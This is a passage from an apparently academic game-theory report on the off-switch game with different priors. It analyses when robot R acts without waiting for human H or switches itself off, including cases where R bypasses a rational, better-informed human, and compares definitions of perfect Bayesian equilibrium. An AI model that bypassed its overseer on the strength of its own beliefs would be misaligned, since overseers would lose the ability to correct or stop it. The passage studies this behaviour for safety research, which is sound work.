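Each player $i$ (H or R) still forms its interim belief $P_i(s \mid o)$ by Bayes' rule, but starts from its own prior $P_i$. H and R agree on $P(o \mid s)$, the probability of each observation in each state. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, make the same assumption about a sender who chooses what evidence a receiver with a different prior will see. They call such evidence "commonly understood", meaning that if both people knew the state, they would agree on the probability of every result. For example, a warehouse robot and its operator may disagree about how often shelves collapse, but they agree about how often the scanner misses a crack.

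Both priors are common knowledge. Otherwise H would need a belief about R's prior, R would need a belief about that belief, and so on. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, designed his theory to avoid this regress. Common knowledge of the priors also means H learns nothing from hearing R's prior. Van den Steen (2008), in *Authority versus Persuasion*, treats a manager and an employee the same way: they openly disagree about the right decision, neither has private information, and neither changes their mind when they meet.

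Each prior gives every state a positive probability. The game doesn't include the state's true distribution because the players' choices don't depend on it. That distribution matters only to an outsider who wants to know which player's prior was more accurate.

Harsanyi developed most of his theory for players whose beliefs come from one shared distribution, and later extended it to players whose beliefs do not. Kojevnikov and Song (2025), in *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors*, give a general definition for the second case. A set of strategies is a *Bayesian equilibrium* if, after every observation, each player's strategy maximizes that player's expected payoff under their own belief, given the others' strategies. Each expectation uses only one player's belief, so the definition doesn't need a shared distribution. Theorists who assume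 a common prior often let the condition fail for observations with probability zero. Kojevnikov and Song require it for every observation, because players with different priors may disagree about which observations have probability zero. They prove that an equilibrium exists under a condition that holds in every game with finitely many states, observations and moves.

### A signal that is right four times out of five

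The following example is original to this report and small enough to check by hand. R is considering an action that yields +1 if the state is good and −1 if it is bad. Stopping the action yields 0. R observes nothing. H sees a signal that reads "good" or "bad" and is right with probability 0.8 in either state. H's prior probability that the state is good is $h$, and R's is $r$.

No common prior fits these beliefs unless $h = r$. Neither player observes the state, and if $h \neq r$ they would assign different probabilities to it after the same signal, so their beliefs fail the first condition of the test for a common prior.

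R has no private information, so H learns nothing about the state when R waits. We can therefore solve the game by backward induction, starting with her move. After a good signal, she plays ON if "good state, right signal" is more probable than "bad state, wrong signal":

$$0.8h > 0.2(1-h), \quad\text{which means}\quad h > 0.2.$$

After a bad signal, the good state requires the signal to be wrong, so she plays ON if

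$$0.2h > 0.8(1-h), \quad\text{which means}\quad h > 0.8.$$

So H follows the signal if her prior lies between 0.2 and 0.8. Above 0.8 she allows the action regardless of the signal, and below 0.2 she always stops it.

R can work all this out because it knows H's prior. It expects a payoff of $r - (1-r) = 2r - 1$ from acting at once and 0 from switching itself off. Its expected payoff from waiting depends on which of her three strategies H will use.

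If she follows the signal, the action goes ahead in 80% of good states and 20% of bad ones. Waiting is then worth

$$0.8r - 0.2(1-r) = r - 0.2.$$

Waiting then beats acting when $r - 0.2 > 2r - 1$, or $r < 0.8$, and beats switching off when $r > 0.2$. If H always allows the action, waiting has the same result as acting, and R prefers both to switching off when $r > 0.5$. If she always stops it, waiting has the same result as switching off, and R prefers acting to both when $r > 0.5$.

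The table gives R's best replies for all pairs of priors, leaving out the boundaries, where at least one player is indifferent.

| | $r$ below 0.2 | $r$ from 0.2 to 0.5 | $r$ from 0.5 to 0.8 | $r$ above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h$ below 0.2 (H never allows) | switch off or wait | switch off or wait | act | act |
| $h$ from 0.2 to 0.8 (H follows the signal) | switch off | wait | wait | act |
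| $h$ above 0.8 (H always allows) | switch off | switch off | act or wait | act or wait |

If the two priors are equal, waiting is always among R's best replies. Waiting can also be the best reply when the priors are far apart. With $h = 0.25$ and $r = 0.75$, R values waiting at 0.55 and acting at 0.50, so it waits. R and H disagree about the state, but both think the signal is reliable enough that the decision should follow it.

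The thresholds come from the signal's accuracy. If the signal is right with probability $q$ (above one half), the same steps show that H follows it when $h$ lies between $1-q$ and $q$. Waiting is then worth $qr - (1-q)(1-r) = r + q - 1$ to R, and it beats both alternatives when $r$ lies between $1-q$ and $q$. As the signal improves, the two middle cells of the table grow until they cover almost every pair of priors. When $q = 1$, H knows what the action is worth, as in the original game, and R waits whatever the priors are.

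### What three disagreements cost

In each case below, R's only best reply is a move other than waiting. Each of the last two columns gives the value of R's move and the value of waiting under one player's prior.

| $r$ | $h$ | R's move | Under R's prior | Under H's prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | act | 0.80, against 0.70 for waiting | 0, against 0.30 for waiting |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | act | 0.40, against 0 for waiting | −0.80, against 0 for waiting |
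| 0.1 | 0.9 | switch off | 0, against −0.80 for waiting | 0, against 0.80 for waiting |

When R's prior on the good state is 0.9 and H's is 0.5, R bypasses H even though H is rational, has the same payoffs and is better informed. R would like to know the signal, but it disagrees with what H would do after a bad one. R gives a bad signal a probability of 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26. After seeing one, R would still give the good state a probability of 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69, and would expect about 0.38 from going ahead, but H would stop the action. R's expected loss from waiting is therefore 0.26 × 0.38, or about 0.10, which is the difference between its expected payoffs of 0.80 from acting immediately and 0.70 from waiting.

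According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, R has a positive incentive to leave the switch alone if H is somewhat rational and R is uncertain about what she wants. In this section's example, H is perfectly rational and R is uncertain whether the action is good for her, but R's incentive to wait is −0.10. Wängberg and colleagues treat the off-switch game as non-cooperative because R and H may have different ideas of what is good for H. In their model, R refuses to let H decide if it thinks she is too irrational. When the priors differ, R can refuse even though it knows she is rational.

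R's choice to act instead of waiting lowers the expected payoff by 0.30 under H's prior and raises it by 0.10 under R's. Whenever H follows the signal and R acts, this loss and gain add up to the gap between the priors, here 0.40. In general, acting gains $(2r - 1) - (r - 0.2) = r - 0.8$ under R's prior and loses $0.8 - h$ under H's, and the sum is $r - h$. So if the priors are close, both amounts are small, although a small change in $r$ can still switch R's move. With $r = 0.81$ and $h = 0.79$, R acts, which gains 0.01 under its prior and loses 0.01 under H's. With $r = 0.79$, R would have waited.

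Neither prior may give the true expected loss from R acting instead of waiting. If the state is good in a fraction $t$ of such situations, acting yields $2t - 1$ on average and waiting yields $t - 0.2$. R's decision to act is therefore better than waiting if $t$ is above 0.8 and worse if it is below.

When R is at 0.7 and H at 0.1, she would stop the action even after a good signal, which raises her probability only to 0.08/0.26, or about 0.31. R therefore sees no difference between waiting and switching itself off. Van den Steen's employee faces much the same choice. The manager wants decision X, while the employee thinks with probability $\nu$, above one half, that Y is right. Both gain if the project succeeds. The right decision raises the probability of success by $\alpha$, and success is worth $\gamma$ to the employee. Choosing Y instead of X therefore gains the employee

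$$\alpha\gamma\nu - \alpha\gamma(1-\nu) = \alpha\gamma(2\nu - 1)$$

by the employee's own belief, so the employee obeys only if disobedience costs at least this much. With $\alpha\gamma = 1$ and $\nu = 0.7$, the gain is 0.40, the same as R's. The manager's confidence doesn't appear in the formula. In the off-switch example, too, once H's prior is below 0.2, lowering it further doesn't change R's choice.

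When R's prior is 0.1 and H's is 0.9, the disagreement is reversed. H would allow the action even after a bad signal, so R switches itself off to stop her from approving it when R expects harm. By her prior, this loses 0.80 in expected payoff. Since R can shut down without asking, H's control of the switch can't protect her from a robot that is too pessimistic.

### Why redundancy no longer guarantees waiting

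R has no observations in this example, so its observations are trivially redundant, and under a common prior there would be an optimal pair in which R always waits. H always playing ON has the same result as R acting at once, so that guarantee depends on H's best strategy being at least as good for R as her always playing ON.

When the two priors differ, H's best strategy is the one worth most under her own prior, $P_H$. With $r = 0.9$ and $h = 0.5$, that strategy is to follow the signal, which is worth 0.30 under $P_H$, while always playing ON and always playing OFF are each worth 0. Under R's prior, following the signal is worth 0.70 and always playing ON is worth 0.80. R chooses using its own prior, under which H's best strategy is worth less than always playing ON.

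The redundancy result still holds for each prior separately. Under $P_R$, the highest possible payoff is 0.80, which the players get if R waits and H always plays ON. Under $P_H$, the highest possible payoff is 0.30, which requires R to wait and H to follow the signal. R waits in both pairs, but neither pair is an equilibrium. H would not always play ON, because this is worth nothing to her, and R would not wait for an H who follows the signal. We therefore can't predict how the two will play by finding an optimal pair under one player's prior.

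### Information that makes R stop waiting

Suppose R's prior is 0.9 and H's is 0.7. If H has no signal, she allows the action, because her expected payoff from it is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40. R therefore expects 0.80 whether it acts or waits, so waiting is one of its best replies.

Now suppose that H receives the signal. Because her prior lies between 0.2 and 0.8, she follows it, and waiting is worth only 0.70 to R. Acting is still worth 0.80, so it is now R's only best reply. The signal would have raised H's expected payoff from 0.40 to 0.50 if R had waited, but R acts, so her payoff stays at 0.40.

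In Garber and colleagues' example, where H is better informed and R is less deferential, R has private information and the optimal payoff rises. In this game, R knows nothing that H doesn't, and H gets no benefit from her signal.

More information can leave both players worse off by their own priors. Suppose R's prior probability of a good state is 0.9 and H's is 0.6. H has an alarm that sounds in half of the bad states and never in a good one. If it sounds, she knows the state is bad and stops the action. If it doesn't, her probability of a good state is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.75, and she allows the action. R expects 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.85 from waiting and 0.80 from acting, so R waits. H then expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.40.

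Next, H also receives the 80% signal, whose errors are independent of the alarm. If the alarm is silent but the signal is bad, "good" has a weight of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for her and "bad" has a weight of 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.16, so she now stops the action. If the alarm is silent and the signal is good, she allows it. From R's side, waiting is now worth

$$0.9 \times 0.8 - 0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.71,$$

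and R acts instead.

| H's information | R's move | Value to R by its prior | Value to H by her prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | wait | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| Alarm and signal | act | 0.80 | 0.20 |

If R had kept waiting, the extra signal would have raised H's payoff to 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.44. Because R stops waiting, H also loses the benefit of the alarm.

Under a common prior, extra information of this kind can't lower the optimal payoff, because the players can ignore it. With different priors, H would have to persuade R that she will ignore the signal, but R knows that her own interests will lead her to stop the action once she sees a bad reading.

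Van den Steen describes a related effect. A manager may gather public evidence to persuade an employee who would have obeyed anyway. If the evidence supports the employee's view instead, the employee may become confident enough to disobey. In that case the evidence changes the employee's beliefs, whereas R's beliefs about the state are the same in both rows of the table.

### Turning different priors into different payoffs

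A change of variables turns the two-prior game into one with a common prior. Take any pair of strategies, let $o$ stand for both players' observations together, and write $u(s, o)$ for the common payoff that results in state $s$ when they see $o$. R's expected payoff before anyone observes anything is

$$\sum_s P_R(s) \sum_o P(o \mid s)\,u(s,o) \;=\; \sum_s P_H(s) \sum_o P(o \mid s) \left[\frac{P_R(s)}{P_H(s)}\,u(s,o)\right].$$

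The right-hand side multiplies and divides by $P_H(s)$ and changes nothing else. But it is also the expected payoff of a robot that has H's prior and whose payoffs in each state are multiplied by the weight

$$w(s) = \frac{P_R(s)}{P_H(s)}.$$

Since the two sides are equal for every pair of strategies, R ranks its strategies the same way in both games. After R makes a particular observation, its expected payoffs in the two games differ only by a positive factor that is the same for all its moves, so its best move is also the same. H's prior and payoffs are unchanged. The two games therefore have the same equilibria. Alonso and Câmara apply this conversion to their sender, multiplying its payoffs by the ratio of the sender's prior to the receiver's.

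For $r = 0.9$ and $h = 0.5$, the weights are 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 in the good state and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 in the bad one. R's payoffs from the action become +1.8 and −0.2, and H's are still +1 and −1. Under the shared even prior, R values acting at

$$0.5 \times 1.8 - 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.80.$$

H follows the signal as before, so waiting is worth

$$0.5 \times 0.8 \times 1.8 - 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.72 - 0.02 = 0.70.$$

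A loyal robot that puts the good state at 0.9 behaves like a robot that shares H's even prior but gives successes nine times as much weight as failures. When R's prior is $r = 0.1$ and H's is $h = 0.9$, the weights are 1/9 on successes and 9 on failures, so R behaves as if a failure mattered 81 times as much as a success.

The weights also show which of H's decisions R would object to. Alonso and Câmara prove that one person's updated belief can be calculated from the other's and the ratio of their priors, without knowing what evidence they saw. If H's current probability of a good state is $p$, then R, given the same evidence, would have the probability

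$$\frac{1.8p}{1.8p + 0.2(1-p)}.$$

This exceeds one half when $p$ is above 0.1, while H allows the action when $p$ is above 0.5. They therefore disagree about what to do only if the evidence leaves $p$ between 0.1 and 0.5. A bad reading of the 80% signal lowers $p$ from 0.5 to 0.2, which is inside this range. A bad reading of a 95% signal would lower it to 0.05, where R would stop the action too.

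The converted game has a common prior, but the players no longer share a payoff. A modeller therefore still can't solve it by searching for the pair of strategies with the highest common payoff, and has to find an equilibrium instead.

Alonso and Câmara warn that the converted payoffs are often hard to interpret or to defend on economic grounds. In one of their examples, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a project whose benefit is 1, 1.5 or 2. Effort is worth the same to the politician in all three cases. The politician assigns these benefits probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, while the bureaucrat assigns 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50. Converting to the bureaucrat's prior multiplies the politician's payoff from effort by 0.85/0.10 = 8.5, 0.10/0.40 = 0.25 and 0.05/0.50 = 0.1. The politician now seems to care 85 times as much about effort on the worst project as on the best, a preference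 that neither of them holds.

### Which priors allow the conversion

The conversion fails if R thinks a state is possible and H gives it probability zero, because computing the weight would require dividing by zero. In a game with H's prior, such a state never occurs, so no payoff attached to it could affect R's choices. In the opposite case, where only H thinks the state is possible, the weight is zero and the formula still works. But if R then observes something that could occur only in that state, Bayes' rule doesn't determine R's beliefs. Neither problem arises if H and R give positive probability to the same states.

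Kojevnikov and Song use a more general conversion. They choose a shared prior under which the state and all the players' observations are independent, rather than using either player's own, and multiply each player's payoffs by the ratio of that player's beliefs to this shared prior. The shared prior must not give probability zero to anything that a player thinks possible, a condition they call *absolute continuity of beliefs*. With finitely many states and observations, a uniform distribution always meets this condition. It can fail if, for example, H and R both read the same number from a continuous scale with perfect precision, and then Kojevnikov and Song's proof that an equilibrium exists doesn't apply.

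In the 0.8-signal example, let the four combinations of state and signal be equally likely. With $r = 0.9$, R believes that their probabilities are 0.72, 0.18, 0.02 and 0.08, so dividing by 1/4 gives these weights:

| | Good signal | Bad signal |
|---|---|---|
| Good state | 0.72 ÷ 0.25 = 2.88 | 0.18 ÷ 0.25 = 0.72 |
| Bad state | 0.02 ÷ 0.25 = 0.08 | 0.08 ÷ 0.25 = 0.32 |

If H follows the signal, waiting is worth (2.88 − 0.08)/4 = 0.70 to R, as before. H's payoffs also need weights. With $h = 0.5$, she gives the state that matches her signal a probability of 0.8 and the other state 0.2. Dividing these by one half gives weights of 1.6 and 0.4. She therefore values ON at (1.6 − 0.4)/2 = 0.6 after a good signal and at −0.6 after a bad one. In this version the signal carries no information about the state, and she follows it only because her payoffs depend on it.

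For a two-player off-switch game, using $P_H$ as the shared prior is usually simpler, because H's beliefs and payoffs stay the same and the whole disagreement appears in R's payoffs.

### How a different prior differs from a different goal

If both priors give positive probability to the same states, the weights $w(s)$ are positive, so $w(s)\,u_a(s)$ is greater than $w(s)\,u_o(s)$ exactly when $u_a(s)$ is greater than $u_o(s)$. The players therefore agree about whether the action should go ahead when they both know the state. At $r = 0.9$ and $h = 0.5$, R gives failures little weight, but it goes against H only while it is uncertain, and it would not act if it knew that the state was bad.

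The converse also holds. R's choices depend only on the difference that the action makes in each state. Write $D_H(s)$ for $u_a(s) - u_o(s)$ in H's payoffs and $D_R(s)$ for the same difference in R's. Suppose that R shares H's prior but has different payoffs, and that in every state $D_R(s)$ and $D_H(s)$ are both positive or both negative. Then R behaves exactly like a loyal robot with the prior

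$$P_R(s) = \frac{1}{k}\,P_H(s)\,\frac{D_R(s)}{D_H(s)},$$

where $k$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For instance, take a robot that shares H's even prior, values a success at 1 and counts a failure as a loss of only 1/9. The formula gives the good state a weight of 0.5 and the bad one 0.5/9, which is a prior of 0.9 for good.

H can't tell this careless robot from an overconfident loyal one by watching their play. Showing the robots more evidence about the state wouldn't help, because the conversion works for every observation structure. She would need other information, such as a record of how the designers set R's prior and payoffs. This also bears on Morris's comparison of utilities and probabilities, because a difference in either can lead to the same behaviour when utilities can vary from state to state.

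A robot that gains from the action in a state where H loses differs from a loyal robot with a different prior. Suppose that the action gives R a payoff of +1 in both states. If both players knew that the state was bad, R would still want to act and H would want to stop it. Priors that give positive probability to the same states only produce positive weights, so no such prior could make a loyal robot want to act when it knew the state was bad. Hellman rejects the common view that anything can happen once theorists give up the common prior, and the off-switch game supports Hellman's position. Different priors can make R act, wait or switch itself off, but if H can tell for certain whether the action would do good or harm, R can safely leave the decision to her.

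## Choosing a definition of perfect Bayesian equilibrium

If R observes nothing, H should learn nothing about the state from its decision to wait. The example with the 80% signal relied on this, but Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee it. Suppose H and R both give the good state a probability of 0.6. If H follows the signal, waiting is worth 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.40 to R and acting is worth 0.20, so R should wait. But suppose instead that R always acts, and H would take a wait as proof that the state is bad and play OFF. Waiting is then worth 0 to R, so acting is its best reply. H's plan is also her best one, given that belief. The belief looks absurd because R has no information to reveal, but Bayes' rule doesn't exclude it. R never waits, so applying the rule to a wait would mean dividing zero by zero.

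Definitions of perfect Bayesian equilibrium (PBE) differ in which beliefs of this kind they allow. In the lecture *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, Battigalli (2026) complains that game theorists use the concept widely without having agreed on what it is.

### What all the definitions share

Every definition starts from an *assessment*, which is a strategy for each player together with a belief at each information set. An information set is a group of situations that a player can't tell apart when it has to move. In the off-switch game, R has one for each of its observations, and H has one for each of hers, which she reaches only if R waits. An assessment therefore lists four things:

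- the probabilities $\beta_R(\cdot \mid o_R)$ with which R acts, waits or switches itself off after each observation $o_R$;
- the probability that H plays ON after each observation $o_H$, if R waits;
- R's interim belief after each observation;
- H's belief about the state and about R's observation, after each $o_H$ and a wait.

All the definitions require *sequential rationality*, meaning that each player's strategy is the best one from every information set onward, including those never reached, given the player's belief there and the other player's strategy. Suppose the File Deletion Game had a third version of the operating system on which both kinds of code work. No belief about the code would justify playing OFF on that version, so H couldn't plan to do so, even if R never waited. She could plan it in a Nash equilibrium, which only requires each strategy to be a best reply before play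 begins, because a plan she never carries out doesn't affect her payoff.

The definitions also agree about beliefs on the path of play, meaning at information sets that the players reach with positive probability. With a common prior $P_0$, H's belief after a wait must be

$$\mu_H(s, o_R \mid o_H) = \frac{P_0(s)\,P(o_H, o_R \mid s)\,\beta_R(\text{wait} \mid o_R)}{\sum_{s',\,o_R'} P_0(s')\,P(o_H, o_R' \mid s')\,\beta_R(\text{wait} \mid o_R')}.$$

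This is the usual formula for an interim belief with one extra factor, the probability that R waits after seeing $o_R$. The denominator is the probability that H sees $o_H$ and R waits. If the denominator is zero, the formula doesn't determine H's belief, which is then called *off-path*.

*Weak PBE* puts no restrictions on off-path beliefs. Subgame perfection, an older way to exclude bad plans, requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every part of the game that can stand alone as a game. But according to lecture notes from MIT, this has no effect when payoffs depend on chance moves that players don't fully observe at the start, because the only such part is then the whole game. In the File Deletion Game, for example, H doesn't know which code R has when R waits, so we can't treat her decision as a game of its own until we specify what she believes.

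### A robot that always acts

Changing the probability of version 1.0 in the File Deletion Game from 0.5 to 0.4 shows how much depends on off-path beliefs. Legacy and modern code are still equally likely on either version, and the payoffs are the same: +3 for legacy and −5 for modern code on version 1.0, and −1 for legacy and +5 for modern code on version 2.0.

R sees the code but not the version. Running legacy code immediately is worth 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 to R, and running modern code immediately is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 5 = 1. If H would respond to waiting by playing OFF, waiting and switching off are both worth 0 to R, so R runs either kind of code immediately.

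H would answer with OFF only if she held suitable beliefs. Let $p$ be her probability for legacy code after R has waited. Playing ON is worth

$$3p - 5(1-p) = 8p - 5 \ \text{ on version 1.0, and } \ -p + 5(1-p) = 5 - 6p \ \text{ on version 2.0.}$$

OFF is a best reply for the human on version 1.0 if $p$ is at most 5/8, and on version 2.0 if $p$ is at least 5/6. She could, for example, give legacy code a probability of 0.5 on version 1.0 and 0.9 on version 2.0. Since R never waits, these beliefs are off-path, and the assessment is a weak PBE.

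The expected payoff is (0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.8. The players could do better if R ran legacy code at once but waited when the code was modern, and H played ON only for version 2.0. Waiting when the code is modern would then yield 0.6 × 5 = 3, and the expected payoff would be (0.6 + 3)/2 = 1.8.

H's beliefs in the first equilibrium are odd. Before R moves, she thinks the code is independent of the version. R can't see the version, so its decision to wait can't depend on the version. Yet once R waits, she thinks legacy code is much more likely on version 2.0 than on version 1.0.

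### Definitions that rule this out

The best-known definition comes from *Perfect Bayesian equilibrium and sequential equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1991). Game theorists call its central condition "no signaling what you don't know", meaning that a player's move can't reveal information the player didn't have when making it. The original definition covers games in which everyone sees all the moves and the players' private information is independent. According to *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* (Watson, 2025), the definition requires beliefs about a player's private information to depend only on the public record and that player's latest move.

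The modified File Deletion Game belongs to this class. H's private information is the version, R's is the code, and R's latest move is the same on both versions, so H's probability for legacy code after a wait must be the same number $p$ on both versions. This number can't be both at most 5/8 and at least 5/6. The next table shows what happens for each $p$ if R is supposed to act on both kinds of code.

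| H's belief in legacy code | H plays ON | Does R want to keep acting? |
|---|---|---|
| below 5/8 | only on 2.0 | no, waiting on modern code is worth 3 instead of 1 |
| between 5/8 and 5/6 | always | yes, but waiting is just as good |
| above 5/6 | only on 1.0 | no, waiting on legacy code is worth 1.2 instead of 0.6 |

At exactly 5/8 or 5/6, H is indifferent on one of the versions and could randomise there, but R would keep acting only if she played ON with probability 1. An equilibrium in which R always acts therefore survives, but only if H would have allowed everything.

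R's indifference in that equilibrium is fragile. If H accidentally presses OFF with a small probability $e$ on both versions, waiting is worth only $1-e$ times as much as acting, so R strictly prefers to act. If she makes this mistake more than 1.5 times as often on version 1.0 as on version 2.0, R prefers to wait when it has modern code, because her accidents mostly prevent crashes.

*Sequential equilibrium*, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982, implies the same restriction. It treats every unexpected move as a mistake, or *tremble*. The modeller writes down a sequence of strategies in which the players make every possible move with positive probability and the probabilities of mistakes shrink to zero, then calculates beliefs for each by Bayes' rule. The equilibrium beliefs must be the limit of beliefs calculated in this way.

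Suppose R waits by mistake with probability $\varepsilon_L$ on legacy code and $\varepsilon_M$ on modern code. These probabilities can't depend on the version, because R's strategy can't. On version 1.0, H's odds for legacy code after a wait are

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.5 \times \varepsilon_L}{0.4 \times 0.5 \times \varepsilon_M} = \frac{\varepsilon_L}{\varepsilon_M}.$$

On version 2.0, 0.6 replaces 0.4 and cancels in the same way. The ratio can approach any limit as the mistakes become rarer, so $p$ can be any number from 0 to 1, but it must be the same on both versions. For instance, if mistakes are always three times as likely on legacy code, $p$ is 3/4 and H always plays ON.

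Battigalli (1996), in *Strategic Independence and Perfect Bayesian Equilibria*, objects that it can be hard to prove that a suitable sequence exists, and that mistakes are a strange basis for the theory's restrictions on beliefs because they play no direct part in sequential rationality. He proposes to replace mistakes with *strategic independence*, under which information about one player's strategy is irrelevant to beliefs about another's, even after a surprise. If we count chance as a player, this also requires H to hold a single belief about the code. The first objection matters little in a one-round off-switch game, where the modeller only has to choose the relative probabilities of R waiting by mistake after each observation.

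Fudenberg and Tirole extended their condition to general games and claimed that the extended version was essentially equivalent to Kreps and Wilson's. Battigalli showed that it is weaker. For the off-switch game, the important part of the extension is that a player's move doesn't change the relative probabilities of any two situations that player couldn't tell apart. R can't distinguish version 1.0 from version 2.0 when both have legacy code, so their odds are still 2 to 3 after it waits. The odds are also 2 to 3 for modern code, so H's odds between the two kinds of code are the same on both versions. The condition also settles the opening example. If R observes nothing, it can't distinguish any states, so its waiting can't change the odds between them.

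### Definitions that allow it

*AGM-consistency and perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Part I* (Bonanno, 2010) replaces mistakes with a ranking of all the game's possible histories from most to least plausible. ("AGM" refers to Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, whose theory describes how to revise beliefs after surprising news.) If a player's strategy gives a move positive probability, the history after that move is as plausible as the one before it. Otherwise, the new history is less plausible. Chance moves never reduce plausibility. At each information set, the player gives positive probability only to the most plausible histories there, and Bayes' rule relates the probabilities of equally plausible histories.

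The always-acting robot passes this test. One ranking that works has the histories in which R hasn't moved, or has acted, at the top. Just below them are R waiting with modern code on version 1.0 and R waiting with legacy code on version 2.0. The other two ways for R to wait are further down. After R waits, H is certain that the code is modern if she has version 1.0 and legacy if she has version 2.0, so she plays OFF on both.

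Bonanno also gives a quick way to show that such beliefs can't belong to a sequential equilibrium. If they did, we could number the levels of the ranking so that any given move lowered plausibility by the same amount from every history in an information set. Waiting with legacy code would then lower plausibility by the same amount on both versions, and so would waiting with modern code. But in this ranking, waiting with legacy code lowers plausibility more than waiting with modern code does on version 1.0 and less on version 2.0, so no such numbering exists.

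Merotto and Wolitzky (2026), in *Conditional Probability Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, require only that beliefs fit into a single *conditional probability system*, a consistent set of probabilities for every event conditional on every other event, even one with zero probability. The modified File Deletion Game has 16 possible outcomes, so a full system would contain about 4.3 billion conditional probabilities. However, Merotto and Wolitzky prove that two numbers for each of the game's 25 positions are enough: a rank $r$, which measures how surprising the position is, and a positive number $p$, its relative probability among positions of the same rank. At an information set, a player assigns probability only to the positions with the lowest rank there, in proportion to their values of $p$.

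If a strategy makes a move with positive probability from a position that the player on the move considers possible, the next position keeps the same rank and its $p$ is multiplied by the probability of the move. If the strategy never makes the move, the rank has to rise, but $p$ can take any value. These numbers support the equilibrium in which R always acts and H would answer with OFF:

| Position | 1.0, legacy | 1.0, modern | 2.0, legacy | 2.0, modern |
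|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before R moves | rank 0, $p$ = 0.2 | rank 0, $p$ = 0.2 | rank 0, $p$ = 0.3 | rank 0, $p$ = 0.3 |
| After R waits | rank 1, $p$ = 0.5 | rank 1, $p$ = 0.5 | rank 1, $p$ = 0.9 | rank 1, $p$ = 0.1 |

After a wait, H assigns legacy code a probability of 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5 on version 1.0 and 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9 on version 2.0, as required.

Merotto and Wolitzky allow this kind of belief deliberately, because they think mistakes may be correlated. In their example, firms A and B decide at the same time whether to invest, and firm C sees only B's decision. C gains from investing only if A or B invests. In equilibrium all three invest. If B doesn't, sequential equilibrium requires C to remain certain that A did. Merotto and Wolitzky think C might reasonably suspect a shock that hit both A and B.

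Bonanno's definition and Merotto and Wolitzky's are both sensitive to when chance draws the version, which shouldn't matter. In Garber and colleagues' game, chance draws the whole state before R moves. But R can't see the version, so we could let chance draw it after R's move without changing what anyone knows or can do. Then, if R waits, chance draws version 1.0 with probability 0.4 and version 2.0 with probability 0.6 for each kind of code. Because these probabilities are the same for each kind, they cancel when H updates, so H assigns the same probability to legacy code on both versions. Both definitions now rule out the equilibrium. Watson objects to definitions that give different answers for strategically equivalent games.

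Watson's own condition, *plain consistency*, doesn't have this problem. If a player regards two parts of the game as independent and receives separate news about each, the player must update its beliefs about each part separately, using Bayes' rule wherever possible. In the opening example, R's waiting is news only about R's strategy, and the signal is news only about the state. H's belief about the state must therefore come from her prior and the signal, so she can't treat the wait as proof that the state is bad.

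Watson developed the condition partly for models in which one player designs an experiment for another. Suppose a designer wants the other player to approve a project, and neither knows whether the state is 0 or 1. The two states are equally likely, and approval is worth 1 to the other player in state 1 and −2 in state 0. The designer's best experiment always reports "1" in state 1 and reports it half the time in state 0. A report of "1" then raises the probability of state 1 to 2/3, which is just high enough for the other player to approve. But in one weak PBE, the designer chooses a fully revealing experiment because the other player would take any other choice as a sign of state 0. Plain consistency rules this out because the designer doesn't know the state when choosing the experiment.

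Plain consistency does not rule out the always-acting robot in the File Deletion Game. After an unexpected wait, H needs a new theory of R's strategy. On version 1.0 she can suppose that R waits only on modern code, and on version 2.0 that it waits only on legacy code. In both theories, R's choice depends on the type of code, which R sees. Plain consistency restricts how a player's beliefs change from one of its information sets to the next, but H's information sets on the two versions never follow one another, so she need not use the same theory at both. Watson acknowledges that beliefs may depend on a player's private information in this way, and Merotto and Wolitzky give an example with the same gap.

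The table compares the definitions. "Bad-news wait" is the opening example, in which R observes nothing and H would take a wait as proof of a bad state. "Always-OFF reply" is the File Deletion equilibrium in which R always acts because H would answer any wait with OFF.

| Definition | Condition on off-path beliefs | Implies subgame perfection | Bad-news wait | Always-OFF reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
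| Weak PBE | none | no | allowed | allowed |
| Plausibility-based PBE | one ranking of histories, with Bayes' rule within each level | yes | allowed if chance draws the state first | allowed if chance draws the version first |
| Conditional probability PBE | one set of ranked probabilities | yes | allowed if chance draws the state first | allowed if chance draws the version first |
| Plain PBE | separate updating about independent parts of the game | yes | ruled out | allowed |
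| No signaling what you don't know | moves reveal only what the player who made them knew | yes | ruled out | ruled out |
| Sequential equilibrium | beliefs are limits of independent mistakes | yes | ruled out | ruled out |

Every sequential equilibrium satisfies all the other definitions. Neither plain PBE nor conditional probability PBE is stricter than the other, because each allows some beliefs that the other rules out.

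### Which rule suits a shutdown game

Correlated mistakes are conceivable in a shutdown game. R might run on the same computer as the script, and a fault in version 2.0 might make R freeze when it loads legacy code, which would look like waiting. H would then have good reason to treat a wait differently on the two versions. But a modeller who has such a fault in mind can include it in the game as a chance event with a small probability. The wait is then on-path, and Bayes' rule determines H's belief.

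A strict rule also helps isolate the effect of H and R having different priors. In the File Deletion example above, H and R share a prior, yet a permissive definition allows an equilibrium in which R never consults H and would lose by doing so. If a modeller found the same behaviour in a two-prior game under a permissive definition, it could be caused by the priors or by arbitrary off-path beliefs. Requiring mistakes to depend only on what R has observed rules out arbitrary beliefs as an explanation.

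### The definition for two priors

In the adapted definition, each player uses Bayes' rule with its own prior, and H and R agree about everything else, including strategies and small mistakes. An assessment is a *two-prior PBE* if it meets three conditions.

1. After each observation, R's belief comes from $P_R$ by Bayes' rule.
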